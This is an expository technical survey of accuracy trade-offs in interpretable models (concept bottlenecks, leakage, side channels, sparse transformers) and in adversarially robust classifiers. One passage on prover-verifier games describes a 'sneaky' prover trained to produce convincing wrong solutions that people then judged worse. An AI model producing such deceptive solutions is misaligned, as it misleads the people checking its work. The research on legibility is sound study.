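For an x-ray of a knee, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the label is the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who notices that the network has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur can correct the bone spur score and see how the prediction changes.

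Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways to train such a model, all of which need training examples with concept labels. Independent training fits $g$ to the true concepts and fits $f$ to predict the label from the true concepts, so the two parts meet only when the model is in use. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces, which lets $f$ adapt to the mistakes $g$ tends to make. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

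$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

where $L_Y$ is the loss on the label, $L_{C_j}$ is the loss on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With $\lambda=0$ this is an ordinary network.

They tested all three on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The x-ray column gives the root mean square error on a four-level severity scale.

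| Model | X-rays, error in grade | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. Radiologists use these same concepts when they assign the grade, so the list leaves out little that matters. On the birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and the other two models' rates were about 6.5 points higher. Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck models competitive, which is too generous a description of the sequential model, since it made 39% more errors than the ordinary network. The model in the last row of the table is a fairer baseline than the ordinary network because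 it also learned from the concept labels. The joint model's error rate on birds was 3.7 points higher than that baseline's.

The loss of accuracy came from tying the bottleneck layer to the concepts, not from the layer's small number of units. When Koh and colleagues removed the narrow layer from the ordinary network, its error on birds fell only from 17.5% to 17.3%. The average concept error was 3.4%, which with 112 concepts means about four wrong scores for each photograph.

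The way they labelled the birds may also have contributed. Individual annotations were noisy, so they gave every bird of a species the same concept values by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, even one whose wings are out of view. A network can get the label right for that bird only by recognising it as a crow from other features. Its score for "black wings" is then partly a guess about the species, which the concepts are supposed to explain.

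### How concept scores carry hidden information

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information that helps predict the label but is unrelated to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a photograph shows a man. The model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", and the label predictor uses that information.

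Leakage is possible because the scores are usually graded. Suppose a data set contains equal numbers of young men, young women, older men and older women. Age then gives no information about sex, so a model given only whether someone is young will predict their sex correctly half the time. Now suppose the network scores "young" as 0.9 for young men, 0.6 for young women, 0.4 for older men and 0.1 for older women. Rounding these scores puts everyone in the right age group, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the exact score also determines the person's sex, and a flexible label predictor can learn this relationship, raising label accuracy from 50% to 100%. The explanation "the model predicted a man because the person is young" would then be wrong, because the prediction depends on the exact score and not on whether the person is young.

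High concept accuracy therefore doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* proposes a more direct test, which trains one linear classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the model's scores, then compares them as the number of concepts grows. If the scores predict the label better than the true concepts do, they must contain extra information. The test can miss part of a leak, since a linear classifier with a single cut-off could get only three of the four groups in the example right.

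The training method determines how easily leakage arises. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) cites earlier work that found it in joint and then in sequential training. Both methods train the label predictor on graded concept scores, so it can learn to use extra information encoded in them. Independent training uses only the true concepts, which carry no such information. According to *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), joint training carries the greater risk because the label predictor can shape the concept scores to improve its predictions.

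This makes the bird results harder to interpret. The joint model's error rate was about four points lower than the independent model's. Some of that advantage may come from leakage, and some may be real, because the joint model also predicted the concepts slightly better (3.1% error against 3.4%). To the extent that the scores leaked, the joint model's loss of 2.4 points understates how much accuracy would be lost by predicting birds from the named concepts alone.

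Other tests suggest that concept scores often depend on the wrong parts of an image. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) cites a study in which models still predicted a concept after the part of the image containing it was covered. The survey also compares ten concept-based designs on six weaknesses, including leakage, and finds that none deals with all six.

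### Side channels

A strict bottleneck discards any information that the task needs but the concept list omits, as the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If two species of gull differ only in a feature that isn't on the list, no label predictor can separate them. Many newer models therefore add a side channel, a second path that carries unnamed information $z$ from the input to the label predictor. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) notes that these models often match the accuracy of ordinary networks whichever concepts they use.

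That success raises the same concern as leakage. If a model is equally accurate with a good list of concepts and a poor one, its predictions may depend little on the concepts. In the extreme case, the side channel encodes the answer itself, and a person reading the concept scores learns nothing about the prediction.

Debot and Marra measure this by switching the side channel off. They write the model's prediction as

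$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c,z}p(c\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,z)$$

and then replace $p(z\mid x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that doesn't depend on the input, such as the average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of cases in which the predicted label stays the same. A score of 60% means that four predictions in ten change when only the concepts can tell one input from another. (They state that a score of 60% on 1,000 test cases is accurate to within two points with 95% confidence, but the inequality they use gives about 4.3 points.)

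Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. So they added a penalty for differences between the predictions made with and without the side channel. On a collection of 200,000 celebrity photographs, their most accurate linear model for predicting whether a person is young reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also moved the largest weights from unnamed signals to concepts such as grey hair. Much of the reliance on the side channel therefore came from how the model was trained, and removing it lowered accuracy by about a fifth of a percentage point.

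The penalty reduced accuracy far more in a second task, adding two handwritten digits. The concepts are the digits, so they determine the sum completely. Yet models with a linear label predictor were either very accurate and entirely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. Additive scores failed on exclusive-or for the same reason. On that pattern, a side channel can carry the combinations "first yes, second no" and "first no, second yes", so the linear layer only has to add them. Insisting on a simple last step may therefore move the complexity into the side channel, where it is harder to see. Models with a neural network as the label predictor could do without the side channel, but nobody can read how they combine the concepts.

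### Concept layers in language models

Concept bottlenecks were first used with images and tables. They are harder to build into language models because no short list of concepts covers everything people write about. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that designers of language models should treat concepts as just as basic a choice as memory or the way a model divides text into pieces. The company Guide Labs has tried this with a model of eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) said the company had done so "without sacrificing performance". The company's fuller account, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), is more modest, reporting that the model, Steerling-8B, scores within about 10% of the average of open models of similar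 size.

At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers $h$, and a final linear step turns it into a score for every possible next piece of text. Steerling-8B first splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\underbrace{\sum_i k_iK_i}_{\text{named concepts}}+\underbrace{\sum_j u_jU_j}_{\text{unnamed concepts}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{remainder}}$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$ and $K_i$ is the direction representing it. To obtain the names, Madsen and colleagues tagged millions of documents, merged the tags into over 33,000 concepts and trained a classifier to label the rest of the text. Because the last step is linear, each word's score is an exact sum of contributions from the three parts.

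The three parts add up to $h$ exactly only because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts miss, so they would do so even if the concepts were meaningless. The unnamed concepts and the remainder are, in effect, side channels. To limit the remainder, Madsen and colleagues randomly switch it off during training. They also penalise overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but as Debot and Marra point out about similar methods, keeping a side channel's content separate from the concepts does not limit how much the prediction depends on that channel.

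Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to a prediction. This figure includes unnamed concepts, which greatly outnumber the named ones. For example, if the named concepts contributed 1 unit to a word's score, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, concepts would account for 87.5% of the total, but named concepts would account for only 12.5%.

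Their measure of how well the model detects named concepts is also hard to interpret. The loss of 0.002 is an average over the whole library of concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a typical passage contained ten of the 33,000 concepts, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.003 without detecting anything.

A check that training did not directly target gives better evidence that the names mean something. Another language model rated how well the words promoted by each concept in a sample fit that concept's name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. To reduce leakage, Madsen and colleagues also replace the predicted named concepts with the labelled ones during part of training, much as in independent training. During the rest of training, the predicted strengths can still pick up extra information.

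The 10% gap in benchmark scores is a poor estimate of how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the comparison models also used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training and differed in other ways. For a cleaner comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. These included both models that predict the next word and models that, like Steerling-8B, fill in hidden words. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer adds a small performance penalty that does not grow with computing power. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a web post about the paper, adds that with more computing power, models with and without the layer improve at the same rate.

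The fitted slopes are not the same. The best loss at a given amount of computing power $C$ falls roughly as $C^{-a}$, and the fits give these values of $a$:

| Type of model | Without the concept layer | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next word | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Fills in hidden words | 0.053 | 0.072 |

The models with concepts improve faster as they grow, probably for the reason Madsen and colleagues give. The concept library has a fixed size, so it takes up about 89% of a model with ten million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B, which holds back the smallest models most. If the trend continued, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the others, but this explanation makes that less likely. The results are good evidence that the performance penalty did not grow over the range tested, but they give little idea of how large it would be in a much bigger model.

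### Removing most of a network's connections

Concept layers put readable names near the end of a network but leave the earlier layers as opaque as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead try to make every step simple enough to trace. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, contains large grids of weights, and each weight connects one internal signal to another. An ordinary, dense transformer uses nearly all its weights, and a single signal often takes part in many unrelated computations. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

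Training starts with a dense network. After each update, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually lowers the number of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of training, until it reaches the target. Zeroed weights still receive updates, so they can return if they become useful. A milder rule also sets three quarters of the internal signals to zero at any moment.

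To measure how readable the result is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. One is whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they look for the smallest circuit that still performs it:

1. They attach an on-off switch to every node, meaning a single neuron or another internal signal.
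2. When a switch is off, they freeze the node at its average value, so that it no longer responds to the input.
3. They train the switches to keep the error on the task low with as few nodes as possible, until the circuit just reaches a set loss of 0.15. At that loss, the model gives the right continuation a probability of about 86%.
4. They count the connections that remain.

Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. When Gao and colleagues froze the nodes in a circuit and left the rest of the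 network intact, performance on the task collapsed, which is evidence that the model depends on those nodes.

A circuit also made it possible to predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets should close a list, one model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This suggests that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

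In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. The same number of connections is then spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer, and training can arrange them in more ways. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

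The main drawback of sparse models is the computing power they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Some of this is waste that better methods could remove, such as neurons that stop responding during training. But they expect that scattered non-zero weights will never be as efficient as dense grids, and they say their method is unlikely to produce a frontier model. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

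Because training a large sparse model takes so much compute, they also tried using a small one to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model to match an existing dense model, along with linear maps that translate between the internal signals of the two. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other type. This approach doesn't change the dense model's accuracy, but like other post-hoc explanations, the sparse model may not match the dense one everywhere.

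### Whether single weights can be interpreted

A small circuit shows what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Even the tidy circuit for closing strings uses only nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore asked whether a short description can capture when a single weight matters across all the model's inputs.

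They set one weight to zero and find where in the text the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 candidate rules for recognising such places, each as a short program. To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the model's loss by 0.010, but keeping it where the rule applies limits the increase to 0.002. The rule has then recovered 80% of the weight's effect. They also do the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply. If that recovers 10% of the effect, the rule has missed little. A weight passes if the first figure is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

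| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass reliably on ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same text. Sparsity raised the share of interpretable weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. The models in the first and last rows differ in many other ways, including their training text, and code may be easier to describe.

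The drop between the columns suggests that explanations in general can seem clear and then fail on new data. In the dense story model, more than one weight in eight seemed to have a clear meaning until Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the rules on new text. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed, which was better than average. But most of the non-zero weights in these models still failed, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

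### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

A person can sometimes check a neural network's answer without knowing anything about the network. If a language model writes out its solution to an arithmetic problem, a reader only needs to check whether each step is valid. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues used primary-school mathematics problems to train models to write solutions that are easier to check this way (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024).

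Their method trains a strong model, the prover, against a smaller one, the verifier, which learns to judge whether a solution is correct. The prover is rewarded for solutions that the verifier finds convincing, which must be correct when it plays a helpful role and wrong when it plays a sneaky one. The verifier then learns from the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the cycle repeats. As training progressed, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

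The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". But training only for right answers made solutions harder for people to check.

An invented example shows how the reward can lower accuracy. Suppose one method solves 90% of the problems but the verifier accepts only 70% of its correct solutions, while another solves 80% and the verifier accepts 95% of its correct solutions. The first earns a reward on 63% of the problems and the second on 76%. Training will favour the second, so accuracy falls by ten percentage points even though the model could have solved the extra problems.

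Later work on "decoupled" prover-verifier games divides the job between two models to avoid the loss of accuracy. One learns only to solve problems. The other learns to rewrite the first model's solutions in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answers. If the second model leaves every answer unchanged, the pair is as accurate as the solver alone. Any remaining drawback is that some correct answers come without a solution the verifier can follow.

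The rewritten solution is a kind of post-hoc explanation, and the solver may have reached its answer differently. In mathematics this hardly matters, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. But it matters a great deal when someone wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan, because a tidy argument for the refusal would not show whether the model had relied on information it should not have used.

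### Which of these costs might disappear

A strict concept bottleneck's list of concepts limits its accuracy. If 5% of photographs show species that share every concept with one other, equally common species, the model will misclassify at least 2.5% of the photographs, even with perfect concept scores and a larger network. Adding concepts can separate the species and avoid this loss, but the list can become too long to inspect. Users of a model like Steerling-8B can't read 33,000 scores for every word, so they will look at the few largest and assume that the others don't matter.

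Nobody has proved that weight-sparse transformers or legible solutions must be less accurate. Widening sparse networks and rewriting solutions in a separate step both reduce the loss of accuracy, which is consistent with much of it being avoidable. But at present, a sparse model would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to train as an equally capable dense one.

These results also may not apply to the models people use. Gao and colleagues' typical sparse network has eight layers and processes 256 tokens at a time, and each of their tasks has two possible answers. They chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those circuits looked simple. They expect circuits for harder tasks to be very large, and they accept that more capable models may work in ways no simple description can capture. If so, transparency would reduce performance more in the models where people most want it.

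Madsen and colleagues are more optimistic, since their measures of interpretability improved as their models grew. However, their own forecasts show how uncertain such trends are. They used small models to predict how strongly the named and unnamed concepts would overlap in Steerling-8B (less overlap is better). A fit to total computing power predicted 2.16, and a fit that treated model size and training text separately predicted 0.62. The actual value was 1.55, so the second fit was further off, even though it had matched the small models much better.

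## Whether robustness to small input changes must lower accuracy

Robustness must lower accuracy only if the best robust classifier is less accurate than the best classifier overall. Researchers have proved that this is true for some sources of data and false for others, and they disagree about which kind real images resemble.

### A source of data where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues proved their result for an invented source of data with two equally common labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one strong feature, $x_1$, and $d$ weak ones:

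$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

Let $p=0.95$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d$. With $d=10{,}000$ weak features, $\eta$ is 0.03, so each weak feature is normally distributed with mean 0.03 for one label and −0.03 for the other. Its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

The weak features are far more useful together. Their average still leans towards the label by 0.03, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt d=0.01$. The average has the wrong sign only when noise pushes it more than three standard deviations away from the label, so a classifier that uses this sign as its prediction is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

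Suppose an adversary may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon=2\eta=0.06$. Moving each weak feature 0.06 away from the label shifts its mean from 0.03 in the label's direction to 0.03 in the opposite direction. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would for the opposite label, and the sign of their average matches the true label only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

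*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a general formula that explains why such a small change does so much damage. If a model adds up weighted features, an adversary can shift the total by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the sizes of the weights. For an average, the weights sum to 1, so the total moves by the full 0.06. The adversary's changes all push the total in the same direction, whereas random noise in the features mostly cancels out.

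### Why no classifier can avoid the conflict

The theorem covers every possible classifier, including a neural network of any size with unlimited data. Let $u$ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right, and $v$ its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong, averaged over the two labels. Then

$$\text{standard error}=p\,u+(1-p)\,v$$

Suppose the adversary alters the weak features of a positive input whose strong feature is right. The result looks exactly like an unaltered negative input whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier mistakes such negative inputs for positive ones at rate $v$, and for the altered input "positive" is the correct answer. In the same way, an altered input whose strong feature is wrong looks like an unaltered input of the opposite label whose strong feature is right, so the classifier gets it right at rate $u$. This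 attack is one of those the adversary may use, so

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ p\,v+(1-p)\,u\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)\,v+p\,u\big]=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{standard error}$$

The second inequality holds because $p$ is at least one half. With $p=0.95$, robust accuracy is at most 19 times the standard error rate.

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
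| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the last row, and the other rows are nearly attainable. For example, a classifier that follows the strong feature on a random fifth of inputs and the average of the weak features on the rest has a standard accuracy of about 98.9% and a robust accuracy of about 19%. Each point of standard accuracy above 95% therefore lowers robust accuracy by about 19 points. No classifier can reach 95% robust accuracy without losing nearly five points of standard accuracy.

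Whether robustness conflicts with accuracy depends on the size of the attack. If the adversary can change each feature by at most $\eta/2$, the weak features still correlate with the label after the attack. A classifier that combines their average with the strong feature can have a standard accuracy of about 99.9% and a robust accuracy of about 98%.

Tsipras and colleagues also showed how training leads to each outcome. With slightly more informative weak features, ordinary training of a linear classifier gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weights of all the weak features to zero, because under attack they lower accuracy more than they raise it, which makes both accuracies 95%. They saw similar behaviour in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten fives from sevens. The robust version ignored weakly informative pixels,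 and including more of them raised standard accuracy but reduced robustness. This suggests that the mechanism exists in real images, but it doesn't show that the loss of accuracy is inherent there.

### Classes that lie far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not inherent for ordinary image data. Its proof depends on how far apart the classes are. Data are $r$-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. The distance between two images is the difference at the pixel where they differ most, on a scale from 0 to 1.

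For $r$-separated data, consider a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. Suppose an adversary moves an input $x$ with label $y$ to a new point $x'$ less than $r$ away. Since $x$ belongs to class $y$, that class has a member within $r$ of $x'$. Any member $z$ of another class is at least $2r$ from $x$, so

$$\text{dist}(x',z)\ \ge\ \text{dist}(x,z)-\text{dist}(x,x')\ >\ 2r-r=r$$

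Class $y$ is still the nearest, so the classifier is right. This holds for every input and every change smaller than $r$, so standard and robust accuracy are both 100%.

The study then measured separation in four image collections: the MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs of animals in broad groups). Resisting an attack of size $\varepsilon$ without losing accuracy requires a separation of at least $2\varepsilon$.

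| Data set | Usual attack size $\varepsilon$ | Separation needed | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

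All four datasets pass, though SVHN does so by a much smaller margin. The figures exclude a handful of images. In Restricted ImageNet, for example, three images appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog. Including them would make the smallest distance zero.

### How both results can be true

The two theorems rest on opposite assumptions about the data. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, every possible input could have either label, because the normally distributed features can take any value and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. The data are therefore not $r$-separated for any $r$ above zero, and the proof for separated classes does not apply.

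In both cases, ignoring ties, the best possible robust accuracy is the largest share of the data we can keep such that any two remaining inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart, where $r$ is the size of the attack. If two inputs with different labels are closer than that, an adversary can move both to the same point between them, where a classifier can give only one answer. When the remaining inputs meet this condition, the nearest-class classifier labels them all correctly even under attack.

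If the data are $r$-separated, we can keep every input. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, we can keep the 95% of inputs whose strong feature indicates the correct class, because the strong features of the two classes then differ by 2. The classes overlap very little in the usual sense, since the best classifier makes about five errors in 10,000 unaltered inputs. But if each feature can change by just 0.06, 5% of the data cannot be classified robustly.

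Classes can overlap without creating a trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. Suppose an input has one feature, normally distributed with variance 1 and an average of 1 or −1 depending on the label. Because the classes overlap, no classifier can be right more than about 84% of the time. Predicting the label from the feature's sign gives the highest possible standard accuracy, and also the highest possible robust accuracy against any change smaller than 1. A trade-off arises only when the best classifier for unaltered inputs differs from the best one for altered inputs.

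### What separation in a sample can show

The proof requires every possible image of one class to be far from every possible image of another, but the measurements cover only collected images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* acknowledges this and suggests that any images close to one from another class must be rare, since the test sets contain none.

That inference is weak when inputs have thousands of features, because almost any two inputs then differ greatly in at least one. If 60,000 samples were drawn from the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues invented, with 10,000 weak features, it is practically certain that every pair would differ by more than 3 in some feature, 25 times the required separation of 0.12. The samples would easily pass the test, even though no classifier with 99% standard accuracy on this distribution can exceed 19% robust accuracy.

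A control experiment in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* points the same way. When the researchers gave the images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images was 0.231 for MNIST and 0.125 for CIFAR-10. Both are still above the required separation. No classifier can predict random labels on new images better than chance, so passing the test cannot establish that an accurate and robust classifier exists for new images. (The training images of SVHN and Restricted ImageNet did fail with random labels. Restricted ImageNet failed because it contains duplicates.)

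Real image classes may still be well separated. People can see that a faint change to a picture of a dog does not turn it into a cat, which is better evidence of separation than the measured distances. But Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that a robust classifier can be as accurate as a person, but not that it can match the accuracy of the best model.

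Even if the classes are separated, training may not find the accurate and robust classifier. The classifier in the proof is defined using every possible image of each class. To check whether ordinary neural networks could represent such a classifier, the researchers trained some with the test images included. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 100% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy. The network was therefore large enough to fit those images, but it could have memorised them. Without the test images, adversarial training reached 83.5% standard and 43.5% robust accuracy, while ordinary training reached 93.8% standard accuracy. The theorem does not specify how much data or capacity would close that gap.

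### When an allowed change alters the true label

Robust accuracy, as usually defined, requires a model to keep predicting the original label after any allowed change to the input. This can force the model to be wrong if the change alters the correct label. Suppose each input is a number, the correct label is "high" for inputs of 0.5 or more, and an adversary may move an input by up to 0.05. Suppose also that 30% of inputs lie between 0.45 and 0.5, 5% lie between 0.5 and 0.55, and the rest are far from either cut-off in the table.

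| Model's cut-off | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, original label | Robust accuracy, correct label after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 95% | 95% | 65% |

The model with the correct cut-off scores only 65% on the usual measure. Moving the cut-off to 0.55 raises that score to 95%, but only because the model now gives the wrong answer for every number between 0.5 and 0.55. If we instead judge each prediction by the correct label of the altered number, the correct model scores 100% on both measures, so there is no trade-off.

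Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, attribute the apparent conflict to an inexact definition of adversarial changes. They show that under a modified definition, some classifiers are both robust and highly accurate. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) proposes a similar correction for models that predict probabilities. The usual robust error compares the prediction for an altered input $x'$ with the label probabilities of the original input $x$, whereas the proposed error, called SCORE, uses the label probabilities of $x'$ itself. A model that predicted the true probabilities everywhere would then have no robust error, so perfect accuracy and perfect robustness would no longer conflict.

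However, this kind of redefinition can also hide real failures. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, an altered input keeps its strong feature, but its weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The weak features together usually outweigh the strong one, so the opposite label becomes more probable. If we judge a classifier by the label probabilities of the altered input, one that relies on the weak features is right to change its prediction. But if the task is to detect fraudulent loan applications, a fraudster could slightly edit thousands of weak clues. The application would still be fraudulent, but its new features would make it look honest, so the redefined error would count a missed fraud as a correct prediction.

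The right definition therefore depends on what the label describes. If it describes the altered input, as in the example with numbers, the usual definition can create a false trade-off. If it describes a fact the adversary cannot change, such as whether an applicant is lying, the original label is still correct and the trade-off is real.

### How far the best robust boundary moves

When a changed input should still be judged by its original label and the classes overlap, the unavoidable loss of accuracy depends on how much the best robust classifier differs from the best ordinary one. The best ordinary classifier, called the Bayes classifier, predicts the more probable label for each input. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) notes that nobody had found a similar rule for minimising robust error. Such a rule is hard to find because the prediction at one point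 affects the robustness of every input that an adversary could move there.

Equally robust classifiers can also differ in standard accuracy, as *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows. Suppose half the inputs are at 0 and labeled positive, the other half are at 1 and labeled negative, and an adversary can move any input by up to 0.6. No classifier can be robust on both halves, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 50%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" reaches that limit with 50% standard accuracy. One that predicts "positive" below 0.7 and "negative" above it is equally robust and has 100% standard accuracy. Choosing among the most robust classifiers by standard accuracy can therefore avoid some of the loss in standard accuracy.

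Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove that, for two classes, the distance between the robust boundary and the Bayes boundary within any bounded region is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners. The proof covers classifiers of any shape. It assumes that the probability of each class varies gradually and that a different class becomes clearly more probable on each side of the Bayes boundary.

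The loss of standard accuracy shrinks even faster than this distance. The two classifiers disagree only on inputs between their boundaries, where both labels are almost equally probable, so choosing the less probable one adds little error. Within the region, the extra error is therefore at most of order $\varepsilon^2$ for a smooth boundary and $\varepsilon$ for one with corners.

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers when contrasting it with their own. Allowing more flexible classifiers therefore does not avoid the trade-off it establishes. The two results are compatible for other reasons. The strong feature in the earlier example takes only two values, which violates the assumption of gradual variation. The new bound also contains a constant that depends on the data and typically grows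 with the number of features. Under this bound, the loss vanishes as the allowed change shrinks towards zero, but it can still be large for a change that looks small, such as 0.06.

Their guarantee for finite samples also requires the number of examples to grow at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of features. Ignoring constants, that is $10^{15}$ examples for ten features and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and images have far more than ten features.

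### Robustness learned in advance

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, asks whether a model can learn robustness once and then apply it to new tasks. Kumano studies a simplified transformer that learns each task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Each task has two classes of normally distributed points. If the model has enough layers, adversarial training on $T$ tasks with $N$ examples each brings its robust error on a new task close to the lowest any classifier could reach. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T+1/N$. Ordinary training generally does not reach this minimum, even with unlimited data.

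Adversarial training can still reduce standard accuracy with unlimited tasks and examples, and the formula for the best robust classifier shows why. If the features vary independently, the best weight for feature $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}$$

where $\mu_i$ is how far the feature leans towards the label on average, $\lambda_i$ is its variance, and $\tau$ is a number that grows with the size of the allowed change. Without an adversary, $\tau$ is zero, so a faint feature gets a large weight if it has little noise. As $\tau$ grows, low noise matters less, and the classifier relies more on features with a large $\mu_i$.

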